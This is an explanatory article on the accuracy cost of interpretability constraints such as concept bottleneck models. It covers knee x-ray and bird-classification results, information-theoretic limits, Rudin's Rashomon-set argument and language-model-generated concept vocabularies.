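# What it costs to make AI systems reason in human concepts

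## What it means to make a model work in human concepts

A machine-learning model works in human concepts when it gets from input to answer through properties, words or arguments that people already understand. Most models instead turn an image or a text into long lists of numbers and combine those numbers many times to produce an answer. Even the engineers who built them cannot simply read off what the numbers in between represent. Engineers can force a model to be more readable, but the usual worry is that this makes it worse at its job, and researchers disagree about how much worse.

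*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a radiologist working with a model that grades knee arthritis from x-rays. If an ordinary model returned a grade of "severe", she couldn't find out whether a bone spur, a small outgrowth of bone at the edge of the joint, drove that grade. If she could see that the supposed spur was only a flaw in the image, she also couldn't tell the model so and see what happened to the grade.

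### What goes on inside a network

A neural network is a stack of layers. The first layer takes the pixels of the x-ray as numbers, multiplies and adds them using adjustable weights, and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same. The numbers a layer produces for an x-ray are the network's internal representation of that x-ray. The last layer turns the numbers it receives into a grade.

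To train the network, a program runs it on many x-rays that radiologists have already graded, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Held-out test accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples not used in training, so a network cannot score well by memorising the training examples. Engineers call training end-to-end when the error depends only on the final answer and nobody specifies anything between the pixels and the grade.

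Nothing in that procedure refers to bone spurs. One network might have a single number that rises when a spur is present. Another might spread the same information over four hundred numbers that also vary with the patient's weight and the make of the scanner. If both networks give the same grades, they have the same error, so training to reduce that error does not favour the first.

Bone spurs are useful for grading knees, so a good network might learn something like that concept without being taught it, and to some extent this happens. Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes to an ordinary knee network to predict ten clinical features that radiologists had marked on the same x-rays. A linear probe is a simple predictor trained directly on a network's internal numbers. The predictions correlated with the radiologists' values at 0.72 on average, compared with 0.84 for networks trained to predict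 those features. The ordinary network therefore contains much of the radiologists' knowledge, but in a less precise form, and extracting it takes an extra tool such as a probe.

Because training only reduces error on the training data, models also learn to use cues that no radiologist would accept as a reason. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a visible drain predicts the label "collapsed lung" very well but is useless for diagnosing new patients. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on detecting such shortcuts, lists chest drains among the documented cases, along with a hip-fracture dataset in which the identity of the scanner predicted the label perfectly. According to the review *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*, models meant to detect lung disease during the COVID-19 pandemic relied on the font of the text that a hospital prints on its images, or on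 whether the patient was lying down.

### A vocabulary for the model

Most of the research has tried a remedy that starts with a concept vocabulary, a fixed list of human-named properties through which the model has to work. For the knee, the list comes from medicine. Radiologists grade arthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, and they look at bone spurs (osteophytes) and at how far the joint space has narrowed.

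Somebody still has to choose the entries. Koh and colleagues used ten, including calcification. *Automatic Grading of Individual Knee Osteoarthritis Features in Plain Radiographs* used six: spurs at four places in the joint and narrowing on each of its two sides. With a model built on the second list, the radiologist could see which bone the spur is on, but she could not ask about calcification because the model would have no entry for it.

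Knee grading is an easy case for a model that works in human concepts. Radiologists use the named features directly when they assign the grade, so those features more or less determine it. In some other tasks, experts can't list what they go by, so a fixed list of concepts would probably leave something out.

### Constraint and explanation

Having a vocabulary is not enough to make a model work in human concepts. Researchers can build the model so that its answer depends on the named concepts, or they can leave the model as it is and use the concepts to describe it afterwards.

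A concept bottleneck model does the first. One part, g, turns the x-ray x into concept scores, and a second part, f, computes a grade from those scores alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Suppose, with invented numbers, that f computes severity on a scale from 0 to 3 as 0.2 + 0.9 × (spur) + 1.1 × (narrowing), and that the model scores both concepts at 1. The severity is 2.2. If the radiologist decides that the spur is an artefact and sets its score to 0, the severity falls to 1.3. The spur therefore accounted for 0.9 of the 2.2, which answers her question.

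She then tries the same on an ordinary network with a probe attached, and the probe also reports a spur. When she overwrites the probe's reading with 0, the grade stays at 2.2, because nothing runs from the probe back into the network. The probe showed that information about spurs was present, but not whether the grade depended on it. Even if a network prints "bone spur: yes" beside its grade, changing that label won't change the grade if the network computes the two outputs in parallel from the same x-ray.

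*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys readable designs for language models and makes the same distinction. It counts a method as built-in when its readable components are part of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. The concept scores meet this test, but the probe does not.

After-the-fact explanation has the large advantage of leaving the network alone, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. Researchers can also go beyond the probe by changing some of a trained network's internal numbers and seeing what happens to the answer. Gao and colleagues accept that this gives stronger evidence than correlation, but they object that the findings are so fine-grained that they are hard to combine into an account of what the model does. The radiologist would also face a difficulty that Koh and colleagues point out. Even if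 a particular combination of internal numbers tracks spurs well, it is unclear how to change those numbers so that only the model's estimate of the spur changes.

Other explanations highlight the part of an image that mattered most. *Mask of Truth*, a 2025 study that hid different regions of medical images from networks, warns, based on photographs of the eye, that a model may attend to the correct region and still use the wrong feature within it. A highlighted patch at the edge of the knee joint would reassure the radiologist, even though the network might be reacting to something there other than the spur.

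A constraint has limits too. Correcting the spur score is meaningful only if the score tracks spurs, so Koh and colleagues treat accurate concept predictions as a precondition. Even when the scores are accurate, correcting them doesn't show what causes the disease. Swelling may accompany arthritis without causing it and still help a model grade the knee well. A radiologist who edits the swelling score learns how the model produced the grade, but not what would happen if she treated the swelling.

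### Why anyone wants the constraint

The plainest reason to make a model work in human concepts is that its reasoning becomes easier to inspect. A model that relies on chest drains to make a diagnosis does very well on test images from the same hospitals as its training data, because they contain the same drains. If the model had to base its answer on a list of findings in the lung, a drain would be less likely to influence the diagnosis, and a reader who saw a confident diagnosis with no findings behind it would know something was wrong.

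People can also correct a model that works in human concepts. *RoentMod*, a 2026 paper on chest x-rays, reports that hospitals have been slow to adopt models that rival experienced radiologists, partly because the models reach decisions differently from people in ways that are hard to explain, which makes the models harder to work with. If a model gives a spur score, the radiologist can disagree with that score. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten predicted concepts with their true values, the typical error in the grade fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on the 0-to-3 scale. They took the true values from the dataset's annotations, so this simulated a radiologist who makes no mistakes beyond those already in the annotations.

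Oversight applies the same idea when there are too many cases for anyone to look at each one. A hospital that runs the model on thousands of knees could hold back any "severe" grade that comes without a spur or a narrowed joint until a person has reviewed it. It could not write such a rule if the model gave it a list of four hundred unlabelled numbers instead of these named features.

### Where the constraint can go

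The constraint described so far applies to an internal layer, where named scores replace some of the network's own numbers. In models that write text, it can also be applied in other places, where it constrains different things.

One place to apply a constraint is the model's written reasoning. A language model can write out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. For example, it might write that there is a spur on the inner side of the tibia and the joint space is narrow, so the grade is severe. The model reads its earlier words as it writes later ones, so the working can influence the grade. But the network also uses internal numbers, and the grade may depend on something the working leaves out. A constraint here means training or selecting the model so that the text stays informative about how it reached the answer.

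Another is the written solution, the finished report that the radiologist receives. Here, she or a weaker model must be able to follow the argument step by step and find any mistake in it. How the model arrived at the argument does not matter. The performance given up to meet this requirement is called the legibility tax.

Developers shape both kinds of text largely through reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model produces an output, receives a numerical reward, and has its weights adjusted to make higher-reward outputs more likely. As with end-to-end training, if the reward depends only on whether the final grade is right, nothing favours working that a radiologist can follow.

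The last place where human concepts can enter is the reasons given for a decision. Suppose a hospital turns down a knee operation, the patient asks why, and the hospital writes back that the x-ray showed no bone spur. A law that requires such letters applies to the hospital, and its effect on the model depends on how strictly it is enforced. If the stated reason has to be the one that produced the decision, the hospital may have to give up models that cannot supply it. If any plausible reason will do, the hospital can keep any model and write the letter afterwards, so the law requires only an explanation in the sense above.

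### The attribute classifiers of 2009

The belief that making a model readable reduces its accuracy comes in large part from two 2009 computer-vision systems. Both relied on named properties, which their designers called attributes.

Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, built a system to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They computed simple measurements from regions of each face, such as colours and the direction of edges, and trained 65 separate classifiers on them for attributes like "eyeglasses", "senior" and "mustache". A final classifier then compared the two photographs' lists of 65 scores. Some of the attribute classifiers were poor. The one for "wavy hair" was right 64% of the time, compared with 95% for "smiling". Three paid online workers had to agree on each label, and collecting the labels took a month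 and cost a little under $5,000.

In 2009, the readable system's attributes gave 83.62% accuracy on a standard set of 6,000 pairs of photographs. The previous best was about 78.5%, based on the error rates in the paper.

The same paper contains an early hint of what a vocabulary misses. Kumar and colleagues suspected that many cues to identity cannot be put into words, at least not concisely, so they built a second system that described each face by how closely its features resembled those of sixty reference people, such as how much the mouth looked like reference person 12's. This system needed no attribute labels and scored 84.14%, and the two systems together scored 85.29%. The gain of 1.67 percentage points over attributes alone is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence because it is about as large as the variation between the ten parts of the test set. People scored 99.20%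 on the same photographs.

Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, used attributes for another purpose, to recognise animals without any training pictures of them. They took an existing table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with 50 kinds of animal and matched it with 30,475 images (ISTA, *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification*, 2009). The system learned to detect the attributes from images of some of the animals. Given an image of a kind it had not been trained on, it predicted the attributes and chose the animal whose row in the table fitted best.

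Ruohan Gao's course slides (2016), named after the paper *Learning To Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, report that the better of the paper's two methods reached 40.5% accuracy on the unseen animals, compared with 10% for guessing. Ordinary classification reached 65.9%. The 25-point gap can't be attributed to the use of attributes alone, because an ordinary classifier needs training pictures of every animal it has to name, and the attribute system had none for these.

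End-to-end networks soon became more accurate than systems of this kind. Koh and colleagues, who cover this briefly and give no numbers, say that it left "a perceived tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability". Gao, Meng and colleagues still describe an "alignment tax" on representations that have to match human concepts, though they argue in the same survey that newer designs can remain competitive.

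The defeat of the attribute classifiers is poor evidence of how much accuracy a model loses by being readable. Those classifiers relied on image measurements that people had designed by hand. The networks that beat them learned their own measurements from the pixels and also dropped the named attributes, so the hand-made measurements could account for much of the loss. Separating the two effects requires keeping the network the same and changing only whether its answer must pass through the named concepts. Koh and colleagues ran this comparison in 2020.

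## Defining the cost before measuring it

A comparison like the one Koh and colleagues ran gives two accuracies, one with the constraint and one without. There are several ways to calculate a cost from them, and these sometimes rank systems differently.

### Three measures of the same loss

The usual measure is the accuracy gap, which is the unconstrained baseline's accuracy minus the constrained model's when both had the same data and computation. Researchers can also divide the constrained model's error rate by the baseline's, or work out how much more data or computation the constrained model would need to reach the same accuracy.

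*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) reports results on two datasets that rank in opposite orders on these measures. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a strict kind of concept bottleneck model scored 68.9% and the baseline 72.1%. On AwA2, a collection of animal photographs, the same kind of model scored 89.9% and the baseline 91.6%. The accuracy gap is larger on CIFAR-10, at 3.2 percentage points compared with 1.7. But the error rate rose by a larger factor on AwA2, where it went from 8.4% to 10.1% (a factor of 1.20), than on CIFAR-10, where it went from 27.9% to 31.1% (a factor of 1.11).

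How much extra data a model needs depends on how fast error falls as the training set grows. Suppose error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of training examples. To undo a 1.20-fold increase in error, the animal model needs 1.20⁴, or about 2.1, times the data, while the CIFAR-10 model needs about 1.5 times. If error on CIFAR-10 fell only as n^(−1/10), that model would need about three times the data and would again be the worse off of the two. No amount of data is enough if the vocabulary leaves out something essential.

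The right measure depends on who bears the burden. A hospital that must act on every wrong diagnosis would care about the error ratio when the baseline is already very good. A developer with spare computers may prefer to use extra computation, which is one form of the monitorability tax on language models' written reasoning. The analysis below uses the accuracy gap because it is the easiest measure to split into parts.

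Training both models on "the same data" is also harder than it sounds, because a concept bottleneck model usually learns from concept labels that the baseline isn't given. None of the three measures includes the time and money spent collecting those labels, which were considerable for the 2009 face attributes.

### Why a bottleneck cannot add information

Write X for the x-ray, C for the concept scores and Y for the correct answer. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the amount, in bits, by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The model computes C from X alone, so C cannot tell anyone more about the answer than X already does:

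I(C;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

This is the data-processing inequality. The difference between the two sides is I(X;Y|C), the information the x-ray adds about the answer once you know the concept scores. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when p(y|c) = p(y|c,x), meaning that seeing the x-ray as well as the scores doesn't change the probability of any answer. Almudévar and colleagues point out that this condition typically fails in real tasks.

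Predicting through concepts also cannot raise the best achievable accuracy, because a prediction f(g(x)) is still a rule from x-rays to answers. But a model can lose information without losing accuracy. For example, if the concepts don't distinguish a knee that is 95% likely to be severe from one that is 70% likely, "severe" is still the best answer for both.

Suppose a clinic sorts knees into four equally common classes: no signs of arthritis, a bone spur only, a narrowed joint only, or both. Identifying the class takes two bits of information. A model given only whether there is a spur has one bit, which leaves two equally likely classes, so it is right 50% of the time. If it is also given whether the joint is narrowed, it is right 100% of the time.

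Now suppose the model has to predict both concepts from the x-ray, gets each right 90% of the time, and makes its mistakes independently. It then gets both right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. These yes/no predictions carry only about 1.06 of the two bits, so almost half of the information is lost, while accuracy falls by 19 points. Accuracy also depends on how the mistakes overlap. It would be 90% if the same blurred x-rays caused both kinds of mistake, and 80% if the two mistakes never fell on the same knee.

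All of this assumes a strict bottleneck, whose scores carry only information about the concepts. A score of 0.83 instead of a plain "yes" can also carry other information about the answer, which is called leakage.

### Where a gap comes from

A measured gap can have four sources: the vocabulary is missing concepts, the model predicts concepts wrongly, the rule that maps concepts to an answer is too simple, and the constraint makes training harder.

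Leaving out concepts can sharply reduce accuracy. In the clinic, dropping "narrowed joint" from the list lowers the score by 50 points even if the model never misses a spur. Almudévar and colleagues tested an extreme case on two datasets of artificial scenes, MPI3D and Shapes3D. The task was to name an object's shape, and the vocabulary left out some of the factors that vary between scenes. The baseline named every shape correctly, while the strict bottlenecks scored between 24% and 30%. All the models predicted the remaining concepts perfectly, so concept errors can't explain the drop.

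Wrong predictions are harder to assess, because the average accuracy per concept doesn't show how mistakes combine. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard concept bottleneck model had a concept accuracy of 95.6% on CUB, a set of bird photographs, and 97.9% on AwA2, a set of animal photographs. The gap in answer accuracy between this model and its baseline was 21.1 points on the birds and 1.7 points on the animals. If an answer needed twenty concepts with independent errors, all twenty would be right 41% of the time at 95.6% accuracy and 65% of the time at 97.9%. That could explain part of the difference between the gaps, but the baseline matters too. Almudévar and colleagues had a much weaker baseline on the same birds, at 77.4%, and their ordinary concept bottleneck model matched it with 77.6%.

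Too simple a rule can lower accuracy even when the concepts fully determine the answer. Suppose the clinic wants a second opinion on every knee that shows exactly one of the two signs. A four-line lookup table would get all four combinations of signs right. But a rule that adds up weighted concept scores and compares the total with a threshold can get at most three of the four right, which limits its accuracy to 75%.

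Researchers can separate these sources by replacing one part of the model at a time, for instance by feeding in the true concepts. The amount they attribute to each source depends on which part they replace first. In the second-opinion task, a weighted sum of concepts that are each right 90% of the time scores 66%. Correcting the concepts first raises this to 75%, a gain of 9 points, and switching to the lookup table then adds 25. Switching to the table first gains 16 points, and correcting the concepts then adds 18. Attributing 9 points to wrong concepts therefore assumes that the concepts are corrected first.

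The remaining source of a gap is harder training, which can produce one even where a perfect readable model exists. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) illustrates this with rules made of three alternatives, such as "(spur and narrowing) or (spur and swelling) or (calcification and no swelling)". If a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, no algorithm can reliably find such a rule in time that grows only polynomially with the number n of yes/no inputs. The task becomes feasible if the algorithm may instead return an equivalent list of three-part conditions that must all hold. With 20 inputs there are 64,000 conditions to choose from, so the list may be unreadable. Finding the list takes less computation, but the bound on the number of training examples rises from a multiple of n to a multiple of n³.

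### How a constrained model can still score higher

The data-processing inequality limits the best possible model, but in practice people have only the model that training found on a finite dataset. Dziugaite and colleagues treat readability as a restriction from a large class of models to a smaller class inside it, and split a trained model's error into two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the class. Estimation error is how much worse the trained model does than the best one because its training examples were an imperfect sample.

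The restriction can reduce estimation error, because a smaller class of models offers fewer ways to fit noise in the data, but it can never reduce approximation error. If estimation error falls by more than approximation error rises, the readable model has lower total error than the unrestricted one.

The standard bound on estimation error grows with √(d/m), where m is the number of training examples and d is the class's capacity, roughly the number of examples it could fit however they were labeled. With 10,000 examples, and leaving out constants, the bound is 0.10 for a class of capacity 100 and about 0.03 for a readable class of capacity 10. The readable class's advantage shrinks as data accumulates, while any loss in approximation stays. If the larger class contains a nearly perfect model, its bound can fall as d/m instead, which gives 0.01 here, lower than the readable class's 0.03.

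On CIFAR-10, Almudévar and colleagues' ordinary concept bottleneck model beat the baseline, 73.8% to 72.1%. This is weak evidence for the estimation effect, because the model also learned from concept labels and its scores could leak information beyond the concepts. The strict versions in the same experiment scored 68.9% and 62.3%.

### The argument that the cost is often zero

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks the trade-off is largely a myth. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to a well-known chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. The chart was not based on data, and she doubts that comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would be a fair way to draw it.

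Rudin bases her positive argument on the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose error is within some tolerance θ of the best model's. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's film, in which four people describe the same crimes differently. Many different models often fit a finite dataset about equally well. Rudin argues that if the set of good models is large and varied, it probably includes a readable one, and choosing that model sacrifices almost no accuracy.

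Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make this precise. In one version, the readable models are a random sample of all the models under consideration. If there are 100,000 models and 1% are good, 526 readable ones are enough for a guarantee that holds with 99% probability. Semenova and colleagues call this set-up artificial, since nobody picks readable models at random. The readable models might all lie in a region where no model is good.

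Another version drops the random sample and assumes that every good model has a readable model close to it, and that models close to each other have similar errors. A larger Rashomon set then contains more readable models. But these assumptions already guarantee one accurate readable model, however small the set is, because the single best model must also have a readable model close to it with similar error.

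Semenova and colleagues also tested the idea on 38 classification datasets. They used five algorithms, ranging from logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, to random forests, which combine many decision trees. For each split of the data, they sampled 250,000 decision trees to estimate the share of good models. Where that share was largest, all five algorithms performed within about five percentage points of each other.

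Five points is a generous margin, and θ was also 5% in these experiments. A readable model in such a set could still raise the error rate from 2% to 7%, which may be tolerable as an accuracy gap but is 3.5 times as many errors. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) defines the trade-off as existing only when no interpretable model is in the set of accurate models, so a wide enough tolerance can make the trade-off disappear.

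### Tables and pixels

The argument is strongest for tables with meaningful columns, and Rudin mostly restricts her claim to them. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether somebody will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that three rules based on age and past crimes are equally accurate, and that an algorithm took under a minute to find the best such rules for data from a Florida county.

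The columns of such a table, like age or number of arrests, are already human concepts. The model doesn't have to convert its input into concepts, so missing or mispredicted concepts can't cause a gap. A gap can only come from the simplicity of the rule or the difficulty of finding it.

Noise can also help simpler models match complex ones. Whether a person is arrested again depends partly on events missing from the data, and a complex model may waste capacity on fitting them. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) describes how noisy labels make complex models generalise worse, which leads analysts to choose a simpler class, and a larger fraction of the models in that class are then about equally good. The paper demonstrates the last step on 19 datasets. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) states that the trade-off vanishes when there is enough noise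 and the simpler class can represent the complex one well enough.

Transparent models can be less accurate even on tabular data. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which random forests beat the main transparent method by an average of just under 5% in accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a rough way to predict whether a simple model will be accurate enough. If several very different algorithms perform alike on a dataset, a simple model may well match them. This rule is only a correlation, and Semenova and colleagues found datasets where the algorithms performed alike even though they estimated that the share of good models was small.

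Images meet the conditions less well. Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters for pixels and sound, and Semenova and colleagues warn that the decision trees they sampled may be unsuitable for images. A photographed bird's species is also seldom a matter of chance, so a simple model has less noise to benefit from. Rudin's counterexample is a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of the image with parts of training images. She describes it as approximately as accurate as the network it came from, but it has no vocabulary of named concepts, so it avoids the problem of concepts missing from that vocabulary.

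Rudin also objects to the accuracy gap itself. It compares models on the same dataset, so it leaves out any gains from using a readable model to correct the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed dataset. Being able to read the models let her team find and correct errors in the data, which improved performance much more than changing the algorithm did.

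Dziugaite and colleagues show that a readability constraint can lower accuracy, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on the task and the amount of data, so the formal results don't settle whether the cost is positive. In *The Price of Interpretability* (2019), Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues define interpretability through the steps by which someone could build up a model, such as adding one variable at a time, and measure how much accuracy is lost at each degree of interpretability. Even if a readable model at any of these degrees matches an unconstrained model on a small dataset, it may become less accurate than the unconstrained model as data accumulates. The unconstrained model's estimation error shrinks, and whatever the readable class cannot represent accounts for more of the difference.

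## Training a concept bottleneck and comparing it with an unconstrained network

Koh and colleagues took ordinary image networks, resized one layer to hold one number per concept, and added a penalty for getting those numbers wrong. To measure the accuracy gap, they also had to choose and label the concepts, decide how to train the two parts of the model, and train a network without the constraint. Each of these choices can widen or narrow the gap.

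### Choosing and labelling the concepts

For the knees, Koh and colleagues had 18 clinical features that radiologists had marked on the x-rays. They dropped eight because at least 95% of the x-rays didn't show them, which left too few examples to learn from. Keeping these rare features made the predicted grades worse. The remaining ten describe bone spurs, joint-space narrowing and hardened bone in different parts of the knee. (The body of the paper also mentions calcification, but the appendix lists calcified cartilage among the dropped features.)

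The vocabulary also changed the task. Radiologists hadn't assessed most of these features in people who never showed clear arthritis, so Koh and colleagues assumed the features were absent. The concepts then couldn't separate the two mildest of the five grades, so the researchers merged those grades, which produced the 0-to-3 scale. Merging them was reasonable, but it removed a distinction that an ordinary network would probably have made more accurately than the bottleneck.

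Their other dataset was CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, labelled with 312 yes/no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. A single online worker with no expertise in birds labelled each photograph, and one worker might call a belly red where another called it reddish-brown. To reduce this noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", every crow photograph got that label. They then kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species.

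These concepts are class-level, so every photograph of a species has the same 112 labels, even if the bird's wings are hidden. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the class-level labels match the original worker's labels on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Each species also has a unique list of labels, so a model could recognise the species first and then look up the concepts. This is one reason Saralajew and colleagues question whether accuracy on CUB comes from the concepts at all.

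Because each species in CUB has a unique list of attributes, a linear rule that counts matching attributes would name every species correctly from the true class-level labels. Missing concepts and an overly simple rule therefore can't explain an accuracy gap on CUB, which leaves wrong concept predictions and difficulties in training as possible causes. Results on CUB may not carry over to tasks where the list is incomplete, yet Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) found CUB in 72 of 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020 (*Measuring What Matters*).

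### Three ways to train the two parts

As before, g predicts the concepts and f the answer. The i-th training image is xᵢ, its j-th concept label is cᵢⱼ, and its correct answer is yᵢ. The loss L_C measures the error on a concept and L_Y the error on the answer.

Independent training fits the two parts separately, and f learns from the true concepts:

g minimises Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ), and f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ)

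Sequential training fits g in the same way, and then trains f on the concepts that g predicts:

f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

Joint training fits both parts at once:

f and g minimise Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

With independent training, f receives only correct concepts until somebody uses the model. With sequential training, f can adapt to g's mistakes, for example by giving spurs less weight if g often misses them. Joint training also lets g change what its "spur" output represents if that makes the predicted grade more accurate.

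The weight λ sets how much concept accuracy a joint model can give up for answer accuracy. Suppose letting its "red belly" score drift away from the labels would reduce the answer loss by 0.02 but add 0.5 to the concept loss. At λ = 0.01, the weighted concept loss rises by only 0.005, so training will make the change. At λ = 1, it rises by 0.5, so training won't. The joint model becomes an ordinary network as λ approaches zero and behaves like the sequential model as λ grows without limit.

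Koh and colleagues chose λ on held-out data, taking the most accurate model that still predicted concepts well. This gave λ = 1 for knees and 0.01 for birds. When they tried 0.01 on the knees, the concept scores drifted so far that replacing them with the true values, as a radiologist correcting the model would, made the grades slightly worse.

### The 2020 results

Koh and colleagues compared the three bottleneck models with three unconstrained ones. The first, the standard model, had the same architecture as the bottleneck models but was trained without the concept labels. The second had no narrow concept layer. The third, the multitask model, learned to predict both the concepts and the answer, but didn't have to compute the answer from the concepts. For knees, they measured root mean square error (RMSE), a typical distance between the predicted and true grade that counts large misses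 more heavily. For birds, they measured the share assigned to the wrong species.

| Model | Knees, RMSE | Birds, error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.240 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.243 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.199 |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.175 |
| Standard without the narrow layer | 0.443 | 0.173 |
| Multitask | 0.425 | 0.162 |

On the bird task, the jointly trained bottleneck model is 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the standard model, and models trained with the other two schemes are 6.5 to 6.8 points less accurate. On the knee task, the joint model has a lower error than the standard model.

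The multitask model is arguably the fairer baseline, since it learned from the same concept labels as the bottlenecks. Koh and colleagues set it aside because nobody can correct its concepts, but measuring how the constraint affects accuracy doesn't require correcting them. The joint model's gap on birds rises to 3.7 points against this baseline. On knees, its advantage falls from 0.023 to 0.007, which is within the variation between training runs. Most of the apparent benefit on knees seems to have come from the extra labels rather than the bottleneck.

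The joint model passes raw concept scores, which can be any number, to its final layer. When Koh and colleagues converted the scores to probabilities between 0 and 1, the error rate on birds rose from 0.199 to 0.224, an increase about as large as the gap between the joint model and the unconstrained network. They suspect that the conversion makes training harder. Leakage could also explain part of the difference, since a linear layer can make more use of a raw score's exact size than of a probability squeezed close to 0 or 1.

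The knee models also needed less data. A sequential model trained on about a quarter of the x-rays did roughly as well as the standard model trained on all of them. On birds the bottlenecks showed no such saving. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a simplified setting in which every relationship is linear and the answer depends on the input only through the concepts. With k concepts, d input numbers, and noise variances σ_C² in the concepts and σ_Y² in the answer, they compare how far each model's error exceeds the lowest achievable error. With many training examples, the independent bottleneck's excess error divided by the standard model's is at most

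((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With one concept per hundred inputs, the ratio is at most 0.10 if the concepts are a tenth as noisy as the answer, and at most about 0.51 if they are equally noisy. The bottleneck helps most when it has few concepts and people can label them more reliably than the answer. The formula covers only estimation error and assumes no concept is missing.

### Concepts from a language model

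Koh's procedure needs concept labels for every training image, which rules out most large datasets. Two later methods used a language model to write the concepts and CLIP, a vision-language model, to label the images with them. CLIP converts images and phrases into lists of numbers that can be multiplied together to score how well a phrase fits an image.

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's language model GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things usually seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. For a goldfish, the answers included "bright orange color" and "a long, flowing tail". The researchers then removed long phrases, near-duplicates, phrases too close to a class name, and concepts that CLIP couldn't find in the training images.

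The rest of the method resembles sequential training, with CLIP as the annotator. The backbone, a pretrained network that turns an image into features, stays fixed. The researchers train a linear map from these features to concept scores, so that each score varies across the training images as CLIP's score for that concept does. They cube the standardised scores before comparing them, so that images with a strong response count for more, and discard concepts whose scores still match CLIP's poorly. A final linear layer predicts the class using only 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, so that a person can read the rule. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the model used 4,505 concepts and reached 71.95% accuracy, compared with 76.13% for the ordinary network.

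*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar system called LaBo. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, and another model cuts them into short phrases. An algorithm then selects phrases that each fit images of only a few classes and that together cover the different ways a class can look. LaBo uses CLIP's scores directly as the concept scores, so only the final layer needs training. That layer's weights initially link each phrase to the class GPT-3 was describing.

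The baseline for LaBo is a linear probe that predicts the class from CLIP's image features. Averaged over 11 datasets, LaBo scored 63.35% and the probe 51.69% when both had one training image per class. With four images per class they were almost level, and with all the data the probe scored 87.38% and LaBo 85.72%. LaBo starts with GPT-3's knowledge of what each class looks like, while the probe has to learn this from images, so LaBo's advantage shrinks as the number of images grows. Yang and colleagues report that LaBo is 1.5 points more accurate on average across six training set sizes. Five of those sizes have 16 images per class or fewer, so the average is a poor guide to how much accuracy LaBo loses when data is plentiful.

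LaBo also uses up to 10,000 concepts on ImageNet, which makes its decisions hard to explain, according to the 2025 survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*. Adding concepts can raise accuracy regardless of what they mean. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaced the concepts with random combinations of image features. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the accuracy gap with the unconstrained network closed as the number of random combinations grew.

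### A 2026 comparison on a fixed backbone

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) introduced a set of methods called CBM-Suite and measured the gap with the backbone held fixed. They used ResNet-50, a standard image network, and the GPT-3 concepts from the label-free method. They tested on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and Places365, a set of photographs of scenes such as boardwalks and heliports. The unconstrained baseline was a linear probe on the same ResNet-50 features.

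The main change from the label-free method is a non-linear step in the concept predictor. The label-free method uses one linear map from features to concepts and another from concepts to classes, which together amount to a single linear map, much like a probe. Tapli and colleagues added the non-linear step because they found that such a model scores about as well when random strings replace its concepts. The step made accuracy depend on the vocabulary, but it also lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 from 87.96% to 82.27%. The probe scored 91.30%, so the gap grew from 3.3 points to 9.0. Much of the loss in accuracy had therefore been hidden while the model could behave like a probe.

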